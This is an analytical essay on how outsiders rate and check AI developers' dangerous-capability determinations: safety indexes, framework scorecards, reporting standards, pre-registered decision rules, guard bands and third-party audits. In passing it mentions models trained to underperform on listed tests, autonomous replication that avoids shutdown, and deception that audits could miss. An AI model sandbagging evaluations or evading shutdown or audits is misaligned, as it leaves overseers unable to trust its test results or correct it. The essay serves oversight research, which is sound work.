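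The grade for Anthropic's safety framework rose from a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 to a B- in July 2026, even though Anthropic had given up its automatic pause in between. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also praised the policy's detailed thresholds, its responsible officer and its provisions for external review, so a framework's grade can improve even when its commitments weaken. The panel had also gained a member between the two editions, which may have affected the result.

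The risk assessment domain comes closest to examining capability determinations, because it covers the tests a company ran. An earlier grading sheet given to reviewers, the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), lists the scope of the tests, the elicitation methods, the human baselines and the company's own classification (OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5 as High in biology). Reviewers can use this information to judge how thorough the testing was, but FLI does not ask them to judge separately whether the classification was right.

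The Index also has no indicator for whether a company followed its own framework. FLI acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of adherence remain limited across the industry, partly because public information is scarce and no standardized external audits exist. Complaints about individual cases, such as the Midas Project's about GPT-5.3-Codex, fill some of this gap.

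### Scoring the frameworks

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, examined only the frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

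Each criterion receives a score between 0%, for a framework that never mentions the practice, and 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A framework that says "we may consider" scores lower than one that says "we will". One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. The team published a rationale for each of the 780 scores, with supporting quotations and suggested improvements, so a company can contest a particular score, which it can't do with FLI's confidential grades.

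Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest, at 34% and 33%, followed by the Emirati company G42 at 24%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on every criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because Stelling and colleagues deliberately compared a young industry with ones that have managed catastrophic risks for decades.

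Anthropic's lead comes from its scores on governance (49%) and risk treatment (41%). On risk analysis and evaluation, the dimension that covers thresholds, it scored 21%, the same as Google DeepMind and xAI and lower than OpenAI (28%) and Meta (27%). This dimension is more informative about borderline determinations than the overall ranking.

Even a high score there would not show that the thresholds are good. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. They point out that a company could earn points for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

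They also take each commitment at face value, even though a company can break or drop it. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber evaluations. The final framework, published the month after Grok 4's release, omitted those thresholds.

The two ratings are not fully independent, because FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain. Even so, FLI's reviewers put Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. They found Meta's commitments more explicit on risk modelling and more detailed on monitoring after deployment, and found Google DeepMind's wording more discretionary.

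### Reports that do not explain their verdicts

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish strong test results for a model and then conclude that it is not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the conclusion follows.

In April 2025, OpenAI placed o3 below its High threshold for biological capability. It reported four biology tests, describing the first as close to saturation, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain why these results put o3 just under the threshold instead of just over it, or what result would have changed its decision.

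In hacking challenges, a model has to find and exploit flaws in a target program. OpenAI ruled out dangerous cyber capability partly because its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70% of these, but OpenAI did not say what score would be sufficient, so readers could not tell how far short 70% fell.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic wrote that the scores were not directly comparable but gave too little detail to explain the difference. Google DeepMind's score on its one AI research test rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

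In another case, researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model was not dangerous but objects to the argument for that conclusion. In its later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR also disputed the argument but not the conclusion.

A framework score reveals little about a particular determination, as Anthropic's decisions of May 2025 show. Its top score from SaferAI was for version 2.2 of its policy, which dates from that month, as do Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic took precautions with Opus 4 in biology but placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic never identified which tests were decisive. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but a weaker model can still be over the threshold. When it assessed Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic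 had also declared one biology test saturated and no longer valid for a rule-out, but it did not mention this in the report on the newer models.

The cyber section of that report was even vaguer. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4's performance on three simulated networks was "generally higher" than Sonnet 3.7's, but gave no figures. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three. Anthropic concluded that it had ruled out dangerous capability. It may have been right about both models. Its officer, governance rules and planned safeguards raised its framework score, but they are irrelevant to whether these results justified its conclusions.

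No one identified as speaking for a developer replied in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can beat experts on them yet be far less useful in practice. This could explain why o3's results were compatible with a "below" verdict. However, OpenAI had not made this argument in its report, and the commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of transparency about its reasoning was a problem.

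Stein-Perlman says the elicitation examples are cherry-picked because the public record is too thin for a systematic analysis. The examples show that some reports had serious gaps, but not how common such gaps are. Redwood Research has since made a related complaint that tests for misalignment are less reliable than developers suggest.

### Counting what the reports leave out

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, allows a more systematic check. It sets out what a developer should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks so that outsiders can interpret the results. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the number of questions, the elicitation, the human baseline and the results that would rule a capability in or out. Companies gave feedback on the draft. A developer can leave out sensitive details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party that attests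 to them.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) had helped write the standard, and they applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most benchmarks, two of them judged each criterion separately before all three settled disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing the findings. Neither Stein-Perlman nor FLI describes offering companies a chance to respond.

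Of the 23 criteria in their summary, at least one report fully met 8 and partly met another 8. No report met the remaining 7. Individual benchmarks did worse than this combined total suggests:

| Report | Criteria at least partly met, best-documented benchmark |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 applicable |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 applicable |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 applicable |

None of the three developers published a sample question, a full account of its elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed its conclusion. The last omission supports Stein-Perlman's main complaint. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual tests but had not explained how it would combine the results into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh evidence as a whole, and suggest that they publish an indicative set of results that would be alarming,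 which they could later revise.

Missing details can change how a result looks. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other studies, Gemini scored ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. In OpenAI's report, an easier test format hid o3's improvement over the older o1. The two models tied at 59% on a virology test when they had to pick one correct answer per question. In the format the test's designers recommend, which requires picking every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

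STREAM covers only benchmarks in one field, and three reports are a small sample. A broader study, *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and by outside testers such as METR and the UK's AISI. It gave each report 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine items, including its assumptions, the evaluators' access to the model and the integrity of the process. The average score was 0.86.

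Most authors described what they had tested and acknowledged some limitations. They disclosed much less about the conditions of the work:

- 7 of the 20 reports specified the access, computing power or time that evaluators had;
- 3 gave details of how evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these mostly concerned the people who supplied human baselines;
- 4 stated whether anyone had reviewed the work before publication;
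- none explained when the results would become out of date.

All the reports by outside testers scored zero on integrity. An outside evaluation may well be more independent than a developer's own, but that depends on financial and contractual ties that readers of these reports could not check.

Staufer and colleagues scored disclosure, not the quality of the testing, and Reed and colleagues checked only whether developers had reported their methods and reasoning. Good marks from either would mean only that outsiders have the material to judge a determination for themselves.

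### Documents, graders and their interests

Most of these assessments depend on documents that the companies write and can change. Ratings describe a framework on one date, so they can miss changes between editions. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments across successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify what had changed in 64% of material changes. This was true of 70% of weakenings and 52% of improvements. The overall figure fell to 30% when a mention of the general kind of commitment counted as identifying the change.

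These figures should be treated with some caution. A Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries, and no second person coded them independently. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, which raises the 75% figure. Anthropic is an exception to the pattern of silence because it has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its policy from version 2.2 onward.

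Subjectivity affects every rating here, though not equally. Readers can inspect the reasoning behind SaferAI's scores, while FLI publishes only a summary of its reviewers' comments. When Stein-Perlman introduced AI Lab Watch's ratings in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he admitted to not feeling "great about the numbers" and recommended treating the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. It seems sensible to read the other ratings the same way.

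The raters also have interests. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says it wants the Index to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that FLI has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel publicly criticized OpenAI's interpretations of its own framework. FLI says it chose the panel members for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

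Some of the Index's indicators also reflect advocacy. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered FLI's survey. A company could test its models very well and still do badly on both. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalizes companies that release their models' weights, because their customers build the safety controls that their own uses require. SaferAI has a more direct interest in one of its results, since it ranked G42's framework third after helping to write it. SaferAI disclosed that role.

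None of this shows that the grades are wrong. Elon Musk was an early supporter of FLI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), yet his company xAI received an F in 2026. But a reader who doesn't share FLI's view of the danger has less reason to accept its overall grades than to accept the facts it has collected.

Grading companies on what they disclose can also penalize candour. OpenAI was the only company to tell FLI how its external testing related to internal use of a model, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. FLI criticized the company for leaving that period largely unassessed and recommended that it test earlier. The criticism is fair, but the other companies may have done the same or worse without revealing it. OpenAI still had a C+ for risk assessment, so the penalty cannot have been severe. Staufer and colleagues avoid the problem by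 giving full marks to a report that admits and justifies the lack of a review, but evaluators can then score well for describing a weak process.

### Have the ratings changed anything?

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), told Axios that the institute's AI Safety Index survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and cited rising participation as a sign that companies care. Answering the survey is a modest change, however, and it counts towards a company's grade. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) shows that three of seven companies had answered by July 2025. A year later, five of nine had, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, though xAI had stopped participating.

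Companies' public replies have been general. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it was working with independent experts to build strong safeguards and test its models rigorously. Google pointed to its Frontier Safety Framework. Neither statement addressed a particular grade.

The grades offer little evidence of improvement. Of the eight companies graded in both of the latest editions, one rose, four fell and three stayed the same. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. Several companies published fuller frameworks, but FLI notes that they did so as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those deadlines may explain the change better than FLI's ratings do.

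In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a longer-running index of openness, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, reversing most of the gain since the first edition in 2023, when the average was 37. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the raters scored considerably higher. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the table. The index's researchers interpret this as a sign that large developers want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one.

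Some reports have changed in ways critics wanted. The three-benchmark screen that OpenAI described for cybersecurity in November 2025 is close to what Stein-Perlman had asked for five months earlier. His critique may not have been the cause, since OpenAI also needed a clearer rule as its models approached the threshold. The link is easier to trace for METR, which had inside access. In August 2026, Anthropic relied on leading indicators of the kind METR had recommended.

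## Decision rules fixed before testing

Before anyone has seen a score, the developer writes down a decision rule stating which results will lead to which verdict, and files the document where outsiders can later check its date. Scientists call this pre-registration. Ratings and critiques, by contrast, come after the developer has announced a verdict. Pre-registration doesn't make a test more accurate, but an evaluator who has committed to one method can't switch to another after seeing a borderline score without visibly breaking that commitment.

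### What a rule has to settle

A rule has this effect only if it covers every choice that could change the verdict. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 had a fixed question, for instance, but no fixed number of "yes" answers that would count against "below". For the invented test of 100 tasks with a threshold of 50%, a short rule might read:

1. After the developer files this rule, an outside organisation draws 100 tasks at random from a sealed pool. The developer runs the final model on them once.
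2. Before that run, a team spends two weeks looking for the best prompts, tools and scaffold on separate practice tasks. It then freezes the set-up, with a budget of 50 million tokens per task.
3. If the model solves 41 tasks or fewer, the verdict is "below". From 42 to 58, it is "not ruled out", and the threshold's safeguards apply. From 59, it is "above".
4. The team reruns any task that crashes. A task that crashes twice counts as solved.
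5. If the expert trial, which has its own rule, leads to a different verdict, the stricter verdict stands.
6. The responsible officer may replace the verdict with a stricter one. Nobody may replace it with a more lenient one. The developer publishes every departure from this rule, with the reason, alongside the results.

The team can use the practice tasks to work hard on elicitation without choosing a set-up by its effect on the official score. Because a crashed task counts as solved, technical failures can't help the developer.

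Guidance for AI evaluators already contains parts of such a rule. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues that people should agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, rather than debate them while running it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, asks whether evaluators published a timestamped plan before they built the test. The plan should cover what the test will measure, how much access evaluators will have to the model, and how they will select tasks. A developer could do all of this without specifying which scores count as below the threshold. The STREAM standard comes closer to a full rule for biology benchmarks, because it asks which results would rule a capability in or out.

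Some AI researchers have used complete rules in small studies. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) applied its rule mechanically and allowed three verdicts: a pass, a clean negative, and a third for all other cases, which had to state the obstacle and what would remove it. The researchers amended the plan three times, once because a model provider rejected one of their settings, and publicly dated each amendment before the runs it governed. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of robotics models, one rule led to the verdict "cannot be settled at this budget", which would also be an honest answer for some capability tests.

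These studies also show how researchers can handle breaches. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), one run began 77 minutes before the registration timestamp, which broke the study's rule on when runs could start. The researchers reported this and accepted that it weakened their claim, but pointed out that no scores existed until 44 minutes after registration. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) is stricter. Researchers must log any departure with a reason, and an unlogged departure voids the safeguard.

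A developer that does not want to publish a biological weapons test in advance could instead publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match the document if anyone edited the text. It could then release the document later. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) fixed its rules this way, although the researchers note that they kept the file in their own repository rather than with a third-party registry. A company that kept its own files could prepare ten rules, hash them all, and later reveal only the one that gave the verdict it wanted. An independent registry that accepted one rule per model would prevent this.

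These studies show that detailed rules are practical. They don't show that a developer would follow one when a release depended on it, because none of their results determined whether a company could sell a product.

### Guard bands

Testing laboratories have the same difficulty when a measurement is close to a legal limit. Suppose the limit for lead in water is 10 micrograms per litre and a laboratory's measurements are uncertain by 1 microgram. A reading of 9.7 is under the limit, but the true level may be over it. The laboratory can keep a margin, known as a guard band, and accept only readings up to 9.

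Under ISO/IEC 17025 (2017), the international standard for testing laboratories, a laboratory asked for a "pass" or "fail" verdict must agree on the decision rule with the customer when it takes on the work, unless the specification already contains one. ILAC-G8 (2019), guidance from the association of bodies that accredit laboratories, compares the usual rules. Without a guard band, which is a margin between the specification limit and the acceptance limit, a laboratory that accepts a reading right at the limit has a 50% risk of being wrong. With a guard band as wide as the 95% uncertainty, the risk is at most 2.5%. JCGM 106 (2012), a guide from the main international measurement organisations, explains that a margin that protects consumers from bad items also makes producers reject more good ones.

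In the 100-task example, the standard error at a true rate of 50% is 5 points. To keep the risk of a false "below" at 5% or less, the developer needs a guard band of 1.645 × 5, or 8.2 points, so the highest acceptable score is 41. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% scores 41 or less about 4.4% of the time, and a more capable model does so less often. But a model with a true rate of 40%, which is below the threshold, scores 42 or more about 38% of the time and gets safeguards it doesn't need. The right width for the band depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With the invented losses used earlier, society would accept scores up to 43.

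A guard band also changes who benefits from a noisy test. The table compares it with a plain rule that counts any score under half as "below".

| Tasks in the test | Plain rule: chance of "below" at a true rate of 55% | Guard band: highest score accepted as "below" | Guard band: chance of "below" at a true rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 31% | 7 | 15% |
| 100 | 13% | 41 | 62% |
| 400 | 2% | 183 | 99% |

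Under the plain rule, a developer whose model is slightly over the threshold does best with a small test, because chance is more likely to put the model's score below the threshold. With the guard band, that model's chance of a "below" verdict is under 1% at all three test sizes. A small test then mostly hurts a developer whose model is below the threshold, which gives that developer a reason to pay for more tasks.

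The guard band must cover variation between test set-ups as well as sampling error. If scores vary across defensible set-ups with a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined error on 100 tasks is √(5² + 3²), or 5.8 points, and the highest acceptable score falls to 40. With 10,000 tasks, sampling error almost disappears, but variation between set-ups still requires a band of about 5 points. The rule must also fix the number of runs. A developer that ran five independent 100-task tests on a model with a true rate of 50%, and reported only the lowest score, would get a "below" verdict about 20% of the time despite the guard band.

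In laboratory practice, the customer who relies on the verdict helps choose the decision rule. An AI developer both builds the model and tests it. The public would bear most of the harm if a model were wrongly judged to be below a capability threshold, but it has no say in the rule.

### What registration did in heart research

Medicine has the most experience with setting the criterion for success in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded US trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had begun declaring that outcome in a public registry beforehand, only 2 found one.

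Twelve of those 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, researchers might have presented some of these as the main result. An AI developer has the same freedom when it decides, after seeing a dozen test results, which are the most informative.

The study compares two periods, so it can't prove that registration caused the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that industry sponsorship or changes in placebo use explained it. But ordinary treatment had improved by 2000, so new drugs had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Even if registration explains much of the drop, its effect may not fully carry over to AI, because a heart trial usually has one main outcome with a settled definition, such as death or a heart attack.

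### The dispute over Anthropic's 50% figure

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, came close to a fixed rule for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to acquire resources and keep running in the real world while avoiding shutdown. A model with an overall success rate of 50% on tasks listed in an appendix would show early signs of this ability, and so need the next level of safeguards. The five tasks were of a kind that would take an expert about two to eight hours. But Anthropic called them examples and placeholders, and expected to change them substantially. It also introduced them as tests for warning signs, although the main text used the 50% figure to define the level itself.

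In its May 2024 evaluation report, Anthropic treated a score of 50% on the five tasks as a "yellow line". A critic accused the company of quietly turning a binding threshold into a warning. An Anthropic employee replied that "yellow line" was just the company's term for a threshold expressed as a test score. That October, the critic withdrew the accusation after concluding that the policy was ambiguous and had never contained the supposed commitment. Anthropic's model had scored below 50%, so the company had not broken a commitment under either reading.

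People who had read the policy closely disagreed for months about a rule with a numerical threshold, because Anthropic had not made clear which tasks the threshold applied to or whether reaching it would decide the verdict. The company also replaced the placeholder tasks before it revised the policy, and later acknowledged that one could read the old text as requiring the revision first.

The five tasks would also have provided an unreliable warning. If they were a random sample of the tasks the threshold covered, a model able to do 60% of such tasks would still fail at least three of the five about 32% of the time. Anthropic partly made up for this by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. Under that scoring, a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of passing the task.

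### Alert thresholds and the 85% mark

Since then, most preset cutoffs have been used to flag a possible capability, not to confirm it. In Google DeepMind's early warning tests and OpenAI's three cybersecurity benchmarks, a low score rules the capability out, but after a high score the developer must judge whether the model has it.

The twofold threshold in Anthropic's biology uplift trial was firmer, and Anterola and colleagues describe it as pre-registered. A guard band of only 2% would have lowered the highest acceptable result to 1.96, so Claude Opus 4.5's 1.97 could not have supported a "below" verdict. Anthropic was somewhat cautious about the result and called its rule-out for novel weapons "less clear" for this model.

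In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic also gave a figure for AI research. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a test called CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would represent a model that could fully replace its research staff. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, Claude Mythos Preview 54.8% and Claude Mythos 5 50.3%.

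Anthropic published the mark while its best model was 22 points short of it, which made a later score of 86% harder to explain away and is an improvement on the staff survey. But the test covers only one part of research, finding the cause of a known problem, and Anthropic left out tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably. The scores therefore depend on that model's particular weaknesses. A newer model with different weaknesses could look better or worse than it is, which may be one reason Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor.

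CoBench is also relevant only to whether a model could replace Anthropic's researchers. The company's "above" verdict in November rested on the pace of progress, so a strict rule based on the 85% mark would not have produced it.

### Common thresholds for all developers

Two proposals from 2026 would no longer leave the threshold to each developer. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that every company must meet and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

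One proposal for cyberattacks is to convert each company's wording into expected yearly harm, which is the number of attempted attacks multiplied by the chance of success and the damage per success. With invented figures, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success and $1 million of damage per success would cost $20 million. If a model raised the number of attempts to 1,500 and the chance of success to 3%, the cost would rise by $25 million to $45 million. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the model.

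This would expose differences that the present wording hides. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could meet OpenAI's definition of High, which depends on what the model can do, without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, which depends on the harm it adds. But the calculation also gives developers new values to argue about. In the invented example, a company that wanted to stay under a limit of $10 million could claim that its access controls justified a multiplier of 0.3. Anterola and colleagues call their own values illustrative and want better ones from incident data, expert surveys and audits.

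They do not offer a number for biology because there is too little evidence. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If every chance were 50%, the whole attack would succeed 1.6% of the time, and a model that guaranteed success at the planning stage would double that to 3.1%. Researchers can check such estimates for cyberattacks against real incidents and simulated networks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to allow similar checks. The later stages of a biological attack, such as delivery, also lack accepted tests.

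For AI research, they propose measuring the pace of progress, establishing a baseline trend, and determining whether a new model breaks it. Anthropic's threshold already works much like this, and the argument over 1.97 and 2 shows how much the result depends on the details. A common procedure would help if it set the same baseline period, method of dating models and required level of confidence for every company.

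OpenAI has proposed shared limits based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in a sample. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other evaluations. To go beyond the first limit, a developer would have to show mainly that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures over time as a first step.

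Perplexity has advantages for a fixed rule. It is continuous, so it doesn't saturate as quickly as a test with a maximum score, and calculating it requires no human graders. But it is a general measure, which makes it a weak guide to any particular danger. Two models could predict ordinary text equally well even if only one had learned to write exploits. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model gains from tools or a larger computing budget, and those gains can be large in cybersecurity.

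The figure also depends on the sample of text and on how each model divides text into tokens, so companies would have to standardize both to compare results. OpenAI accepts that interpreting any shared standard will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

### Objections and one-way rules

Tests go out of date, which is partly why Anthropic gave up predefined evaluations in 2024. A rule written in January may rely on a test that every new model passes by June.

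This is a good argument against putting the tests in the policy, but a weaker one against fixing them for each model. A developer could leave the threshold in the policy and file a new rule shortly before it tests each model, when it knows which tests still work. The rule could also say how to treat a saturated test, for instance by counting any score above 90% as "not ruled out" whatever the other results. The company's board could approve the acceptable risk of wrongly placing a model below the threshold and leave the choice of tests to the evaluators, so it would not have to approve every change of tests.

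A developer can tune a decision rule to its model even if the rule is fixed before formal testing. Developers test early versions of a model during training, so they may know roughly what it will score when they write the rule. A company that had seen a score of 44 could set the limit at 45 and then follow the rule exactly. It could also train the model to do badly on the listed tasks while leaving the underlying ability in place. Keeping the tasks secret from the developer makes this training harder. To limit tuning of the rule itself, a developer could file the rule before testing the first version, or disclose all earlier scores with it. The developer would still have the advantage of knowing the model better than anyone else does.

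Evidence can also turn up that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. Nobody would have listed the Hugging Face break-in as a test of OpenAI's models, yet ignoring what it showed about them would have been absurd. A one-way rule allows departures in such cases, but only towards caution. New evidence can turn "below" into "not ruled out", but a developer that wants a more lenient verdict has to file a new rule and run a new test. Anthropic made a cautious revision in August, though to a risk rating and not to a capability determination. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to Zvi, Anthropic cited recent security incidents and also reclassified its February rating.

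One-way rules produce more false alarms. Suppose an evaluator applies the limit of 41, repeats every reassuring test once, and accepts "below" only if both results agree. A model with a true rate of 40% would then fail to get a "below" verdict about 61% of the time, compared with 38% for a single test. A developer that expects this may set a lax limit from the start. Zvi wants companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, but similarly concedes that a rule nobody can ever relax is too risky to make strict. Zvi would let companies relax rules on good evidence, but would demand much more of them than now, especially when a release is pending.

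A developer could adopt a waiting period, which would let it relax a rule at any time but apply the change only to models it had not yet begun to test. Under such a policy, when Anthropic decided in April that a literal reading of its threshold for novel weapons was too strict, it would have had to treat Claude Opus 4.7 as over the threshold and apply the better wording only to the next model. Anthropic said that many existing models already met the literal wording, so this could have been a heavy burden for little gain in safety. But Anthropic would also have had a strong reason to find and correct the faulty wording before it had a finished model to assess.

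## Independent review and adjudication of close calls

When a decision rule doesn't settle a case, someone has to use judgment, but it doesn't have to be the developer. In adjudication, someone with no stake in the answer decides a disputed or close case.

Outsiders do a good deal of work on AI models, but very little of it is adjudication. Debates about "third-party review" tend to run four roles together:

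| Role | Question for the outsider | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | What can the model do? | common |
| Argument review | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion? | occasional |
| Adherence review | Has the developer done what its safety framework says? | rare |
| Adjudication | Is the model above or below the threshold? | not at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind |

METR both tests models and reviews arguments about their risks. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, has entries for tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and separate entries for reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in March, May, October and November.

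None of this outside work is binding, and Anthropic and OpenAI could each decide how much weight to give it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research, but the company's "below" determination for Claude Opus 4.6 stood. Irregular's tests of Astra gave OpenAI some grounds for answering "below", but OpenAI answered "above".

The power to request an external review may go unused. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report, but Zvi noted that it had not. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

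### Checking whether a developer follows its framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how an adherence review could work. It suggests three levels of ambition for each of the six questions a company has to settle first. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such a review.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
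|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | a Big Four accounting firm | a Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | a Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What do they see? | high-level documents, such as organization charts and board minutes | also internal procedures, and interviews with staff | also daily operations and technical systems |
| How do they judge adherence? | against the framework's own wording | against a short list of controls | against a detailed list of controls |
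| What does the company publish? | that a review took place | the overall result | a summary report |
| What follows a failure? | no delay | certain steps, such as a release, wait until the company complies in a few key areas | the same, with more key areas |
| When? | whenever the company chooses | every 12 months | every 12 months |

The pairing is meant to cover what each side lacks. The big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little experience with advanced AI, while METR and Apollo Research know the models but had never done a compliance review.

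A control is a specific measure that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. If a company has promised to keep its safety case accurate after release, the controls might include naming two staff members to monitor it and reviewing the threat model every quarter. The reviewer then checks a random set of controls. A developer could write similar controls for capability determinations, such as "the team filed its decision rule before testing" or "the report lists every set-up the team tried". A reviewer could check both without judging how dangerous the model is.

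Homewood and colleagues distinguish adherence from adequacy, which is whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk. A company can follow a weak framework perfectly, or follow a sound procedure and still reach the wrong verdict. An adherence reviewer could have confirmed that Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 as its policy required without checking whether the staff survey offered the right answer options.

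Vague commitments also make independent review harder. Before checking OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a reviewer would have had to choose between two readings of the framework. Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers will sometimes report that they cannot tell whether a company complied, and warn that reviews of very vague commitments may become box-ticking. They suggest that reviewers flag wording that needs clarification, which would help with the next model but not the one under review.

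Their scheme comes closest to adjudication in the row on failures. They give the process for determining whether a model has reached a threshold as an example of a key area, so a company could promise to delay a release until it had fixed any faults the reviewer found in that process. But the company would choose the key areas and could choose to act only on the findings it agreed with.

### Audits at four levels of assurance

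*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader proposal, in which auditors would verify a company's safety claims and compare its practices with laws, industry standards and its own policies. They would examine the whole company, because a company can have a well-controlled public model and a riskier internal one. Four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

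| Level | Typical length | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | weeks to a few months | several versions of the model, some internal information | abilities that need sophisticated elicitation | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | months | also sample logs, decision records, staff interviews and the model without its safeguards | problems outside the sampled areas, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
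| 3, high | several years | all models, training data and relevant staff | very sophisticated deception | several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | continuous | also tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | evasion methods nobody has thought of | several million dollars a year |

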